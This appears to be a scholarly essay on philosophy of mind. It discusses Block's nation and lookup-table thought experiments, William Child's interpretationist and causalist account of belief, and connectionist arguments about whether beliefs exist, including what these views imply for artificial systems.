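One objection is that the system would be too slow to hold a conversation. Block replies that we might meet intelligent creatures who seemed motionless to us until we watched them on speeded-up film. A more serious objection is that a billion people would be far too few, because a machine table needs a separate entry for every combination of a total state and an input. Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, reports Paul and Patricia Churchland's estimate that a table adequate to a human mind would require at least 10<sup>30,000,000</sup> homunculi.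 Nobody can imagine such a crowd, so it is unclear what we can learn from our reaction to a billion people. But other versions of the case assign one person to each nerve cell instead of each entry, which would take tens of billions of people and is much easier to picture.

Hilary Putnam, who had proposed that pain is a functional state, wanted to prevent a swarm of bees from counting as one creature in pain. He stipulated that nothing that feels pain can have parts organised so as to feel pain. This would exclude the nation too, but it would also wrongly imply that you would feel no pain if your atoms turned out to have tiny crews. Block thinks the relevant difference is that the crews leave your psychology and nerve cells as they were, whereas the nation might share neither with you.

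Block does not treat his reaction to the nation as proof. He remarks that no physical thing seems a likely place for experience, "least of all a brain". We overlook this in our own case because we know that we have both brains and experiences. We don't know that the nation has experiences, and we can explain its winces without pain, since its designers built it to copy ours. Functionalists therefore need to give some independent reason to believe their theory. Phillips (2020), in a review of *Blockheads! Essays on Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, suggests that the system's strangeness may also prejudice us, as people tend to deny feelings to those unlike themselves. He finds Block undecided in his later replies to critics. In one, Block rejects the idea that we know how to find out whether such a system is conscious. In another, he says it is not conscious, because it lacks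 the biological mechanisms that experience depends on.

The case is therefore mainly about consciousness, and David Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* classes it among objections to functionalist theories of consciousness. Its bearing on belief is less clear. During its hour, the system could combine pieces of information, change its plans on learning that a door was locked, and walk to a tap that turned out to be dry. Phillips reports that Michael Tye, who is sure that the nation feels nothing, compares it to a large corporation and thinks that corporations literally have minds but have experiences only metaphorically. Someone who agrees with Tye can accept Block's verdict about pain and still credit the nation with beliefs.

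The nation's beliefs might not all be the same as yours, though, since beliefs can depend on a person's surroundings and history. Block points out that a cell-for-cell copy of you, made this morning, would not remember your childhood, because it had no childhood. He sets such cases aside by restricting functionalism to states that depend only on what is inside the person. If Smithies is right that belief requires a disposition to conscious judgement, a nation without consciousness would believe nothing.

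## William Child's account of attitudes and the processing beneath them

Block's nation is a problem for people who think that a belief is an inner state with the right causes and effects. William Child, an Oxford philosopher who writes mainly on Wittgenstein, instead thinks that what a person believes depends on how we could correctly make sense of her, as a whole, from what she says and does. He also thinks that her beliefs and desires causally explain her actions. Many philosophers have supposed that these two views conflict. In his doctoral thesis, *Causation and Interpretation* (1989), Child asked whether they do, and in *Causality, interpretation, and the mind*, Child (1994) argued that they do not.

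### A trip to buy bread

In an interview with Richard Marshall, Child summarised his position using the example of walking to the shops to buy bread. Suppose Maya finds the bread bin empty at half past five, remembers that the corner shop shuts at six, decides to buy a loaf and walks there. She goes because she wants bread and believes the shop is still open.

We could also describe the trip without mentioning anything she wanted. Light from the empty bin reached her retinas, nerve cells fired in her brain and spinal cord, and muscles in her legs contracted and relaxed until her body was outside the shop. Child accepts that a complete description of this kind is possible in principle, because people are made entirely of matter, which behaves in them as it does anywhere else.

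His account of how the two descriptions are related has five premises:

1. Maya could not perceive or do anything without a vast number of tiny physical processes inside her.
2. When we say that she wants bread, we are describing her and not those processes.
3. Her inner states need not be organised in a way that matches her beliefs and desires.
4. When we explain her walk by giving her reasons, we explain it causally.
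5. The causal facts about what people think and do supervene on lower-level causal facts.

In the interview and in his essays of 2017 and 2020, Child discusses subpersonal processes without using the word "subpersonal", referring instead to internal physical processes and lower levels of description. Nobody in this debate rejects the first premise, but philosophers dispute each of the others.

### Interpretationism

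The second and third premises come from interpretationism. When we interpret someone, we credit her with beliefs, desires and intentions that make her behaviour broadly rational. Interpretationists think we can explain what it is to have these attitudes by asking what it takes to be interpretable as having them. Child quotes two well-known versions. Davidson wrote that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a person's attitudes is all there is to learn about them. Dennett wrote that a true believer is simply a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict by treating it as having beliefs and desires.

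A neighbour sees Maya hurry past with a shopping bag, try the door of the corner shop, go on to the supermarket and come home with a loaf. He has good grounds for saying that she wanted bread, and he does not have to guess how her brain is organised. In *Wittgenstein, Scientism, and Anti-Scientism in the Philosophy of Mind* (2017), Child finds the same idea in Wittgenstein. On this view, words like "belief" and "intention" get their meaning from their place in our everyday way of describing people, and statements that use them can be true without any particular pattern of matching states in the nervous system.

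The third premise says only that inner states *need not* match a person's attitudes. Fodor would expect Maya's belief that the shop sells bread and her desire for bread to share an inner symbol, but neuroscientists who found one would not have refuted Child. If they instead found a network of connections with no separate state for either attitude, they would not have shown that Maya wants nothing. Hornsby claims this advantage for her own view too. Child told Marshall that, for interpretationists, "the only constraint on the internal processing" is that it produces behaviour that makes the person interpretable as a rational agent, and he went on to say that he agrees with Davidson's interpretationist approach.

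Child still thinks that brain science may be relevant. Wittgenstein discussed a drawing that can be seen as a duck or as a rabbit, and asked whether seeing it as a duck is a kind of seeing or a kind of thinking. He thought that facts about the brain could never settle the question, because it is about our ordinary concept of seeing. Child thinks this goes too far, because we can't rule out that information about the brain will help us decide whether someone's experience has changed, in the ordinary sense of "experience". If the same is true of belief, a brain scan might be evidence about what Maya believes even though "belief" doesn't name anything in the scan.

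### Reasons as causes

Many philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein accept something like the second premise and conclude that giving a person's reasons is not citing causes. Child's fourth premise, which philosophers call causalism, contradicts that conclusion. It goes back to a 1963 paper by Davidson. Suppose Maya wanted bread and also thought a walk would do her good. She had two reasons for going out, but she may have gone only for the bread. Davidson asked how having a reason differs from acting *because* of it, and argued that we have no serious alternative to understanding this "because" causally.

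Jonathan Dancy replied that we need only say that bread was the consideration in the light of which Maya acted, and exercise was not. Child (2020), in *Economics, Agency, and Causal Explanation*, agrees that acting for a reason may be impossible to analyse into anything simpler, but says it is still a causal notion. He points out that many uses of "because" are not causal. The number 7 is prime because only 1 and 7 divide it, and Mary is someone's sister-in-law because she is married to his brother. But neither example explains why an event happened. Child holds that only a causal explanation can do so, and Maya's walk is an event.

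Child's argument depends mostly on this principle, which looks too broad. A man becomes an uncle because his sister has had a baby. His becoming an uncle is something that happened, but the birth does not seem to cause it the way frost causes a pipe to burst. Child could answer that nothing has to change in the man, who may be asleep in another country. He has merely come to meet the condition for being an uncle, as Mary meets the condition for being a sister-in-law. Maya's walk, however, is a change in Maya. If Child restricts his principle to changes like this, it is plausible and still covers actions.

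Some of Child's opponents object that reasons are the wrong sort of thing to be causes, because they are often facts about the world, such as that a door was locked, rather than events inside the agent. Child replies that causal explanations take many forms. A glass may break because someone hit it with a hammer, because it was fragile, or because the washing-up water was too hot. Only the first explanation identifies the event that broke the glass, while the second explains why that event had the effect it did.

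We can understand Maya's desire in the same way. Perhaps the sight of the empty bin prompted her to go. Her desire for bread explains why that sight sent her to the shop and not back to the sofa. So causalists don't have to picture the desire as something inside her that pushes her out of the door. Nor does Child claim that we can define an action as a bodily movement caused by the right beliefs and desires. "Maya walked to the shop" may be as basic as any description we could give.

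### Davidson's anomalous monism

Davidson also had a theory of how reasons can be causes when no laws connect the mind with the body. Call Maya's deciding to buy bread *e1* and her walking to the shop *e2*. His argument then goes like this:

1. *e1* caused *e2*.
2. When one event causes another, there is some way of describing the two on which a strict law covers them.
3. No strict law covers them as a decision and a walk. People often decide to buy bread and then order it online or forget about it.
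4. So there must be another way of describing *e1* and *e2*, in physical terms, on which a strict law does cover them.
5. Any event that has a physical description is a physical event, so *e1* and *e2* are physical events.

Davidson called this position anomalous monism. It is monist because it holds that there is only one set of events, which we can describe in mental or physical terms. He called it anomalous because he thought no strict laws connect events described as mental with one another or with events described as physical.

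Child keeps Davidson's anomalism. A law about deciding to buy bread would have to list every exception, such as the decider's learning that a friend is bringing a loaf. The list would be endless because what counts as an exception depends on what it would be reasonable to do, and Child agrees with Davidson that nobody can turn that into exact rules. One could object that predictions of decisions, like weather forecasts, are inexact only because the subject is so complicated. Child sets out Wittgenstein's answer, which is that the looseness belongs to our psychological concepts themselves, so pointing to the complexity of the nervous system doesn't answer the point. The comparison with weather is also weak because exact laws govern the air even when forecasters can't apply them. Nobody has found such laws for decisions, though an opponent could say it is too early to stop looking.

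Child doubts the monism for a reason he takes from Hornsby. The events that neuroscientists and physicists describe are much smaller and briefer than anything we would call a decision. A single nerve cell fires in about a thousandth of a second, and huge numbers of them fire while Maya makes up her mind. We could try to identify her decision with all the tiny events that take place in her at the time, but Child argues that this collection is not one of the events of physical science. Scientists have no natural way of picking it out and no interest in it, and it does not appear in their theories as a cause or an effect.

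A defender of Davidson might reply that a thunderstorm is surely a physical event, even though a particle physicist has no use for the collection of molecular movements that makes it up. But meteorologists do have a use for storms, and Child doubts that any science of the brain has a similar use for the particular collection that makes up Maya's decision. He could turn out to be mistaken, since this is partly a question for neuroscientists.

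Without the identity, Child needs another account of what makes *e1* a cause of *e2*. He thinks reason-giving explanation is causal because of the kind of explanation it is, and needs no support from a physical law. In many cases there are not two events to connect. For example, someone may hope that Britain stays in the European Union because she believes that leaving would damage the economy. Child regards this as a causal explanation, even though a hope and a belief need not be events.

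Child accepts that many physical events together compose a decision, and that it requires nothing beyond them, although he denies that it *is* any single physical event. He and McDowell both respect everyday psychology, but they differ on how subpersonal processing relates to thought. McDowell thinks that it only enables a person to think, as her blood supply does, though citing her blood supply is much less informative. Child thinks that subpersonal events make up Maya's decision to buy bread, even though "She decided to buy bread" does not describe them. He says this about mental events, but for lasting states, such as her belief that the shop shuts at six, he claims only supervenience in the essay.

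### Whether causalism and interpretationism fit together

If the claim that Maya wants bread is true because it makes the best sense of what she does, then her desire may seem to be just a pattern in her behaviour. A pattern cannot cause the behaviour it consists of. Saying that she walked to the shop because she wanted bread would then be like saying that it rained on Tuesday because the week was wet.

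Child's fragile glass suggests an answer. To call the glass fragile is to say how it would behave if something knocked it, but its fragility still helps to explain why it broke. Maya's desire likewise involves more than this one walk. If the corner shop had been shut, she would have tried the supermarket, and if a neighbour had brought her a loaf, she would have stayed at home. All this was true of her before she set out, whereas a week counts as wet only after the rain has fallen. Child told Marshall that Wittgenstein treats meaning in much the same way. A teacher who tells a pupil to keep adding 2 can mean the pupil to write 1002 after 1000 without having thought of that step. The whole set of abilities and dispositions that the teacher has at the time makes it true that the teacher means this.

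Maya's two reasons are harder to deal with. Usually we can tell which one moved her by asking what she would have done without the other. But if either reason alone would have been enough to get her out of the house, this test doesn't tell us whether she went for the bread, for the exercise or for both. In 1969 Dennett thought the answer lay in the events inside her. Child can't look for the inner state that is her desire for bread, since he thinks there may not be one. He can ask more detailed questions, such as whether she would have taken a longer route on a fine evening. If the answers don't settle the question either, he may have to say that there is no fact about which reason moved her. That will seem wrong to anyone who thinks such questions always have an answer, but Child already agrees with Wittgenstein that there is sometimes no definite fact about whether a person has a particular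 feeling. It would be a small step for him to say the same about reasons.

### What supervenience contributes

Child states the fifth premise as a claim about whole worlds. If two worlds are alike in every lower-level respect, they are also alike in every psychological respect. Since Maya did not go out for milk in our world, she could not have done so in a world that matched ours in every physical detail. Because the comparison includes Maya's surroundings, it allows her attitudes to depend on them as well as on her brain.

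Like any claim of supervenience, this does not explain why the physical facts make it true that she wants bread and not milk. Nor does it show that her wanting bread explains anything, as Child himself says. He defends psychological explanations by arguing that they meet the normal standards for good explanations. They make substantial claims that experience can confirm or refute, and no better explanation of the same thing replaces them. An astrologer's explanation of a failed marriage can be replaced, because we can explain the failure fully without mentioning the planets. Child thinks that physiologists cannot replace "She wanted bread" in this way, because they explain the movements of a body and not why a person went shopping.

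Maya can't go shopping without moving her legs, but a full explanation of those movements doesn't make her desire for bread redundant. That explanation covers only the movements she actually made. If roadworks had closed the street, she would have turned left instead of right, used her muscles differently and still reached the shop. Her desire explains what the two trips have in common.

Although supervenience proves so little, Child insists on it because he thinks that without it, what people want could not affect what they do. He assumes that the physical facts settle all the causal facts. If two worlds differed in what Maya wants but in nothing physical, her body would therefore do the same in both, and the difference in what she wants would have no effect. So supervenience must hold if desires are to explain behaviour, but it gives us no evidence that they do. Someone who believes in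 immaterial souls would reject Child's assumption about physical facts, which he presents as a background commitment and does not argue for in the essay.

Interpretationists may be able to explain why supervenience holds. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, notes that an ideal interpreter would surely not interpret two people differently unless there were some physical difference in them or their surroundings. If her verdicts always match the facts about what people believe, people's beliefs can't differ without such a difference. But Byrne argues that no interpreter's verdicts could always match the facts.

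### Interpretation without an interpreter

Byrne examines the claim that someone believes something if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would say that she does. He finds this claim in Davidson and Dennett, and remarks that Child's view comes in many versions, none quite the same as this one. One difficulty is that the interpreter has beliefs too. A theory that mentions the interpreter's beliefs cannot explain what believing consists in, because it presupposes belief.

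Byrne also imagines people whom an interpreter would get wrong. One gives off rays that confuse anyone who comes near him. Another has extremely sharp senses and believes, on excellent evidence, that nobody is observing him. He would lose this belief as soon as an interpreter arrived, so no interpreter could discover it. A more ordinary example is a walker who glimpses a rabbit in long grass, shows no sign of having seen it, and has forgotten it by the end of her walk. She believed there was a rabbit ahead, and would have said so if she had met a rabbit hunter a moment later. But nothing she did shows this, and real interpreters can rely only on what people actually do.

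The best reply is to drop the interpreter and keep the standards of interpretation. Byrne himself mentions that David Lewis, who also wrote about interpreting an unknown speaker, was asking how the other facts about the speaker *determine* the speaker's attitudes, not how we could find those attitudes out. *Fixing Reference by Maximizing Knowledge* (2025) gives a similar reading of Davidson's "principle of charity", the principle that we should interpret people so that they come out mostly right. On this reading, the principle settles what people's beliefs are about, whatever method their hearers use to find out. If no interpreter has to be present, the confusing rays are not a problem, and the man with sharp senses can still have his belief. The facts that settle the walker's beliefs can include what she would have told the hunter.

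This reply requires interpretationists to say which standards make an interpretation correct, yet they hold that nobody can write these standards out as exact rules. A standard can apply even when no one is there to judge by it, just as a joke may be funny before anyone has heard it. But we might suspect that a funny joke is just one that the right audience would laugh at, which brings back an ideal audience. At the least, the standards seem to come from the way human beings make sense of one another.

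Philosophers also disagree about what the standards are. Suppose that Maya sees a man behind the counter and guesses that he is called Sam, comes from Leeds and used to be a sailor. None of this is true of him, but by coincidence it is all true of his brother, who is in the back room and whom she has never met or heard of. If the correct interpretation is the one that makes as many of her beliefs true as possible, they seem to be about the brother, which is absurd. Timothy Williamson has proposed that a correct interpretation maximises what the person knows. Maya cannot know anything about the brother, but she can know that the man in front of her is wearing an apron, so Williamson's principle favours interpreting her beliefs as being about that man. *Interpretation and Knowledge Maximization* argues against this proposal and two weaker versions of it. The University of Oxford's *William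 Child* page lists Child's article on the subject, "Charity Versus Knowledge Maximization", under 2025.

The choice of principle affects the third premise. On Williamson's principle, to interpret Maya correctly we need to know what she has seen and heard as well as how she moves, because whether she knows something depends partly on how she came to believe it. But neither principle requires her inner states to match her beliefs one by one.

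### What follows for artificial systems

Nothing in Child's five premises mentions nerve cells, so we can ask what they imply about machines:

1. To have beliefs and desires is to be interpretable, by our ordinary standards, as having them.
2. The only constraint on an agent's internal processing is that it produces behaviour that makes the agent interpretable in this way.
3. The processing in an artificial system could produce such behaviour.
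4. So an artificial system could have beliefs and desires.

Child does not draw this conclusion in the interview or in the 2017 and 2020 essays. It is an inference from his premises together with the third step, which is not one of his premises.

In his 2020 essay, Child remarks that when computers trade shares automatically, a fall in the exchange rate can set off a wave of selling without "any process of reasoning or agency at all". He adds that people programmed the systems to sell then, and that no economy could run entirely without human decisions. The remark fits the argument above if he has in mind programs that simply sell when a number drops. Such a program does one thing in response to one kind of change. We gain almost nothing by saying that it *wants* to avoid a loss, since it would go on selling in the same way even if selling had become the surest way to lose money. Child does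 not say whether a more versatile system would be different.

He could resist the conclusion by rejecting the second step. In the interview, he states the constraint for a human being, whose behaviour comes from a brain and nervous system. Perhaps he means only that a person's brain can be organised in any way that lets us make sense of her. It would not follow that anything else we can make sense of has attitudes. Some interpretationists make only the weaker claim that whatever thinks must be interpretable, which allows that something interpretable might not think. But Child wants to explain what it *is* to have attitudes, and he illustrates the idea with Dennett's formula, which applies to any "system". He would need a reason to make an exception for machines, and the five premises do not supply one.

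A household robot might find the bread bin empty, go to the corner shop, find it shut and walk on to the supermarket. We could learn little from this one errand, because being interpretable depends on what the robot would do in many other situations. Anyone who tests language models by their behaviour faces the same difficulty. We would want to know whether the robot would still buy a loaf after hearing that the family had gone away for a month, and whether it could use what it learned about the shop's hours for another purpose. If it kept buying bread for an empty house, we would have less reason to say that it wanted the family to have bread, and more reason to say that an empty bin sets off a fixed routine.

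Opening up the robot would not settle the matter either. Finding no component that stood for wanting bread would not count against the robot, just as finding a tangle of connections in Maya's brain would not count against her. A component labelled "buy bread" would not be enough for a desire if the robot's behaviour as a whole made no sense. Causalism adds that the robot's reasons would have to causally explain what it did, but like the glass's fragility, they could do so without being separate parts of its machinery.

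Supervenience helps even less. It implies that a world physically just like ours would contain a robot with the same attitudes as ours, if ours has any, but it doesn't settle whether ours has any. That depends on whether the right kind of behaviour is enough, however the robot produces it. Anyone who thinks a machine could give every right response by looking it up in an enormous list, and still believe nothing, has to reject Child's claim that producing interpretable behaviour is the only constraint.

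## Whether the inner processing must be of a particular kind

Suppose two systems are in the same surroundings and would behave alike whatever happened to them. If Child is right that inner processing only has to produce behaviour we can make sense of, then either both have beliefs or neither does. Ned Block thought one could have beliefs while the other had none. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he described a machine that could hold a sensible conversation on any subject and yet, he thought, had "the intelligence of a toaster".

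### A machine that looks up its replies

Block began with Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words, so that any sentence containing "father" produced a stock remark about fathers. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore set aside the judge's opinion and considered the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. By "intelligent" he meant able to think or reason at all, not clever, so a system without intelligence in his sense has no beliefs either.

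Philosophers already had objections to defining mental states by behaviour. Someone who wants an ice cream will take one you offer only if she believes that it is ice cream and not axle grease, and a perfect actor can behave as if he were in pain when he is not. Block's machine is meant to behave exactly as if it were thinking when it is not, though it is hard to see how anyone could perfectly pretend to think without thinking.

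People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block imagines a huge team of programmers who write out every conversation in which one party's remarks are all sensible. They might keep the personality consistent by asking what his Aunt Bertha would say. The machine then works like this:

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine searches its tapes for conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B.
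3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine searches for conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence.
5. The machine and the judge go on in this way until the hour is up.

If the judge mentions that the corner shop shuts at six and later asks whether half past six is too late to go, the machine will answer sensibly, because somebody on the team wrote a sensible answer for that exact conversation. Somebody on the team also thought of any good pun the machine makes.

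Block rejects the objection that every machine owes its intelligence to its makers. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, he replies, the intelligence would be the machine's own, just as a child's intelligence is her own although her parents helped to produce it. He says the tape machine is unintelligent because it does nothing with its information except match it and copy it out. It would be just as unintelligent, in his view, if the same tapes had come into existence by a cosmic accident instead of being written by people.

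The machine only types, but Block thinks the idea extends to a robot with eyes and limbs. Its sense organs could register the world in very fine but finite steps, as a digital camera does. Only a finite number of sequences of input could then reach it in a lifetime, and the programmers could in principle list the right movement for each.

### Why it matters little that nobody could build it

Even a list of every possible short message would be too long to store. If a message has 200 characters and each can be any of 30 symbols, there are 30<sup>200</sup> possible messages, or about 10<sup>295</sup>. The observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, which would be far too few even if each atom could store one message.

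Most of those strings are gibberish, but Block's estimate counts only sentences that make sense. He supposes that there are 10<sup>15</sup> such sentences of twenty words each and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, which gives 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations. Storing them as a branching tree, with one reply for each thing the judge might type next, would save space. If the judge types fifty of the hundred sentences, the tree still has about 10<sup>750</sup> branches.

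Block accepts the figure but denies that it answers him. Suppose someone claimed that being a genuine Vermeer is nothing more than looking exactly like one. A copy that matched every brushstroke would refute this, even if no forger will ever be able to paint it, because the claim is about what it is to be genuine. Similarly, if intelligence simply *is* the capacity to respond sensibly, there could not be a system that had the capacity and no intelligence, under any laws of physics. One conceivable exception is enough to refute the claim. (Block also doubts that the machine breaks any law of *psychology*, since how much information fits into a given space is a matter for physics.)

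A lookup table of whole hour-long conversations would be too large to exist in our universe, so anything that converses well for an hour on unexpected subjects must be doing something else. We can therefore treat good conversation as evidence of richer processing without assuming that conversing well is the same thing as thinking.

Our reactions to so vast a machine may be unreliable, but a much smaller pair of devices shows the same difference in organisation. In *What is functionalism*, Block describes a two-state device that reports whether it has received an odd or an even number of 1s. It switches states when it receives a 1 and stays as it is when it receives a 0. For series of up to ten digits, we could replace it with a printed list of all 2,046 possible series, with the right word beside each. Both devices would give the same reports. But if the two-state device fails to switch once,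 its later reports will be wrong too, whereas a misprint in the list affects only one entry. Neither device believes anything, but the two-state device has a state that depends on the digits it has received so far and affects everything it does next, and the list has no such state.

### A body that a computer on Mars controls

Byrne describes a related case that Christopher Peacocke published in 1983. A computer on Mars controls the movements of a human body that has no brain. The computer has an enormous but finite set of instructions, each specifying what a typical human being would do given a certain history and stimulation. The Body, as Peacocke calls it, therefore behaves exactly like one of us in any circumstances. Peacocke thinks it has no propositional attitudes and is "just a Martian marionette".

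Several features of the case could explain this verdict. One is distance, but it seems not to matter. If Maya's brain were on Mars and kept in instant contact with her body in the garden, we would surely say that she still believes the apple tree is ten metres away. Another is the Martians' involvement. If a Martian were watching through the Body's eyes and choosing each movement, the thoughts behind the movements would be the Martian's, just as a two-way radio gives sensible answers only because someone is talking at the other end. But in Peacocke's story nobody on Mars has to know what the Body is doing, because the instructions are already in the computer.

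Byrne suggests shrinking the computer and putting it inside the Body's skull. He thinks this should make no difference to what we say about the Body's mental life, and he finds Peacocke's verdict debatable either way. Once the computer is in the skull, the Body differs from a human being only in how it arrives at its movements, so the case is now the same as that of Block's robot.

Byrne also points out that someone who explains attitudes by what an ideal interpreter would say can tell the interpreter about the computer. But the theory would face a problem if the verdict depended on whether the controllers can *think*, because the interpreter would then have to know whether the Martians are thinkers or are themselves marionettes controlled from Venus. Facts about who thinks are what the theory is meant to explain.

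### Four theories of belief

Gilbert Ryle held that to believe something is to be disposed to act, react, think and feel as if it were so. Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, gives the example of a niece who believes her mother loves her unconditionally. She tells her mother about everything important, feels safe with her, and confesses when she has done something wrong. We understand the confession better by seeing how it fits this pattern, without having to assume anything about the processing underneath. On Eric Schwitzgebel's more recent version, someone believes something to the extent that she fits the stereotype of a person who believes it. The stereotype includes inner speech and feelings of surprise as well as outward behaviour.

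A dispositionalist who counted only outward behaviour would have to say that the look-up robot has beliefs. Ryle and Schwitzgebel also count thoughts and feelings, so they can reply that the robot never ponders anything and is never surprised. This reply is plausible, but we find it plausible because of what we know about the tapes. A dispositionalist who relies on the tapes to show that the robot has no thoughts is treating its inner processing as relevant, even if only as evidence.

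Dennett's 1991 paper "Real Patterns" offers another way to explain belief without identifying it with a part of the agent. If a floor has ten thousand tiles, alternately black and white, we could list the colour of every tile or just say that the floor is chequered. The second description is far shorter and also lets us predict the colours of tiles hidden under a carpet. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list, even if it gets a few items wrong. He thinks of beliefs and desires as patterns in what people do. If we know that Maya wants bread and thinks the shop is open, we can predict where she will go without calculating how her muscles will move.

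The look-up machine's replies contain the same patterns as Aunt Bertha's, so the machine seems to pass this test too. But Dennett had already rejected that result. Block reports that Dennett responded to an early version of the paper in 1978 by objecting that an intelligent system has to avoid a search that grows explosively as its task gets longer. Dennett accepted sensible replies as a mark of intelligence only in systems that avoid such a search.

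Block answers that the condition is itself about inner processing, so it concedes his main point. He also finds it unclear. If a system only has to postpone the explosion while the conversation lasts, some version of his machine might do so. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, human beings may fail, since our methods may work only because our tasks are short enough. The first objection seems correct, though Dennett could accept it and still deny that each belief is a separate item in the head. The second shows that Dennett's condition needs more work.

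Functionalists can more easily deny that the machine has beliefs, because they require states to have the right causes and the right effects on *one another* as well as on behaviour. Maya's belief that the shop shuts at six combines with her desire for bread to make her hurry, and with her belief that a friend plans to go at seven to make her warn him. The machine only records the conversation so far and searches for a match. None of its states plays the role of Maya's belief, because the thousands of conversations in which the closing time matters are stored on separate stretches of tape.

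Block intended his argument to count against functionalism indirectly. Functionalists could respond to examples like the nation of people with radios by saying that inner differences don't matter if they don't affect actual or possible behaviour. The look-up machine undermines that reply, but it does not show that a system could have all the right inner roles and still lack beliefs.

Block offers another example that comes closer to showing this. A robot looks like you and carries a complete description of your psychological mechanisms. When someone asks for its favourite philosopher, it works out from the description that you would say "Heraclitus", and says so. Block thinks it is hardly obvious that working out the result of your thinking is itself thinking. To strengthen the point, he replaces the robot's computer with a tiny man who reads only Chinese and follows a manual about you. But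 if the calculation contains states that affect one another just as your beliefs do, functionalists have a reason to say that the robot has beliefs, whoever or whatever does the calculating. Block admits that his argument about this robot is incomplete, and it supports a much less certain verdict than the tapes do.

Jerry Fodor's representational theory requires more than functionalism does. For Maya to believe that the shop shuts at six, her brain must contain an inner sentence with that meaning. If she wished that the shop shut at six, her brain would contain the same sentence but use it differently. Thinking consists of steps that change such sentences according to their form. The theory explains why anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog, because both thoughts contain the same inner words.

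On Fodor's theory, a system must contain sentences and also reason with them. The look-up machine is full of sentences but does not reason with them. Its tapes contain "The shop shuts at six" in some conversations and "The shop never shuts" in others, and the machine draws no conclusions from either.

### A network that stores everything together

Fodor's requirement may exclude people as well as look-up machines if human memory does not store its contents as separate sentences. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if a certain kind of network is the right model of human memory, then there are no beliefs. They thought it was too early to tell whether it is the right model.

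Their argument starts from the everyday conception of belief as they understand it. Beliefs, on this conception, have contents, act as causes, and are separate enough that one can have an effect while another does not. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau may believe both that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service, either of which would show that the butler is lying about his night away. If Clouseau concludes that the butler is lying, we assume there is a fact about whether he used one belief, the other or both.

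Some older models of memory fit this conception well. In a semantic network, for instance, each remembered proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A programmer can delete one node without changing the others, or see which nodes a search reaches.

Ramsey and colleagues then built another kind of network, called Network A, to tell true sentences from false ones. It had 16 input units, a middle layer of four "hidden" units and one output unit. Each unit carries a number, which it passes on through connections of different strengths, or weights. If every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, as is usual, there are 68 weights. Each hidden and output unit also adds a fixed number, called a bias, to its total input. The researchers encoded each sentence by setting each input unit to 1 or 0. The first eight digits stood for the animal and the last eight for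 the feature, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111.

A standard learning procedure adjusted the weights and biases until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network learned these sixteen sentences, and a dash marks combinations that were not among them:

| | fur | paws | fleas | legs | scales | fins | gills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
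| Dogs have… | true | true | true | true | false | false | – |
| Cats have… | true | true | true | – | – | false | false |
| Fish have… | – | – | false | false | true | true | true |

The experimenters then tested the network on two of the missing sentences. It correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

We can see from the codes why the network has no separate place where it stores "Dogs have fur". Only the code for dogs has a 1 in seventh place, so the seventh input unit is active for every sentence about dogs and for no others. That unit's connections affect the hidden units in the same way whether the sentence is about fur or fins. The network uses the same connections from the hidden units to the output for all sixteen sentences. If we adjusted a single weight to change the answer about dogs and fur, we would probably disturb several other answers.

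Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the added proposition would be one extra node. Network B differed from Network A in many weights throughout the network, and none of these differences by itself encoded the proposition about fish. They add that countless other networks could store the information that dogs have fur and have nothing else in common that connectionist theory could describe. Yet we ordinarily treat people who believe that dogs have fur as alike in a way that supports predictions about them.

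They concluded that in such a network it makes no sense to ask which stored proposition caused an answer. If our memories work like that, nothing in us matches the everyday conception of belief, and beliefs would turn out not to exist, like caloric, the fluid scientists once thought heat consisted of.

### Whether beliefs have to be separate

The network is tiny, and critics doubted that anything like it could hold thousands of propositions or learn a new one without extensive retraining. This did not much trouble its designers, who had claimed only that if memory is like this, there are no beliefs. Replies that challenge this conditional claim are more important here.

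Some deny that our everyday conception includes any claim about how the mind is built. Bogdan (2015) holds that everyday psychology is a social practice of gathering and sharing information about one another, not an early scientific theory of what is inside us. Curry finds no evidence that people ordinarily think of beliefs as inner parts that produce behaviour. People do think that what the niece did depends on what she believes. She would not have confessed if she had not felt sure of her mother's love. But it is a further claim that the belief is an inner part that produced her confession. Curry later argues, in *How Beliefs are like Colors* (2021), that the beliefs we ascribe in everyday life are different from the inner states that some cognitive scientists call beliefs, and that we should not confuse the two. If so, Network A might be evidence against a scientific theory of stored sentences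 without being evidence that Henry lacks his belief about his keys.

*Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* makes a similar point by comparison with physics. Quantum theory does not contain tables and chairs, and gives little support to our ordinary picture of them, but we do not conclude that there are none. Ramsey and colleagues knew that a theory can be badly wrong about things that do exist, as Ptolemy's was about the planets. They replied that one can be too lenient, since by the same reasoning we might say that phlogiston exists and is really oxygen. They admitted that no general rule separates these cases, and that the decision is a "judgment call".

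The example of Clouseau is harder for these replies to handle, because we seem to think that he reasoned from one belief rather than the other. Dispositionalists face the same difficulty as Child does with Maya's two reasons for walking to the shop. If they too have to allow that there is sometimes no fact about which belief a person reasoned from, that would change our everyday conception, but much less than giving up beliefs would.

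Another reply is that the network may store its propositions separately in a way that is hard to see. A word processor can scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, so that nobody could find the sentence by glancing at the contents. Someone who understood the system could still erase that sentence and leave the rest of the document intact. Ramsey and colleagues concede that discovering such a hidden code in their networks would seriously undermine their argument, but they think it is up to their critics to show that there probably is one.

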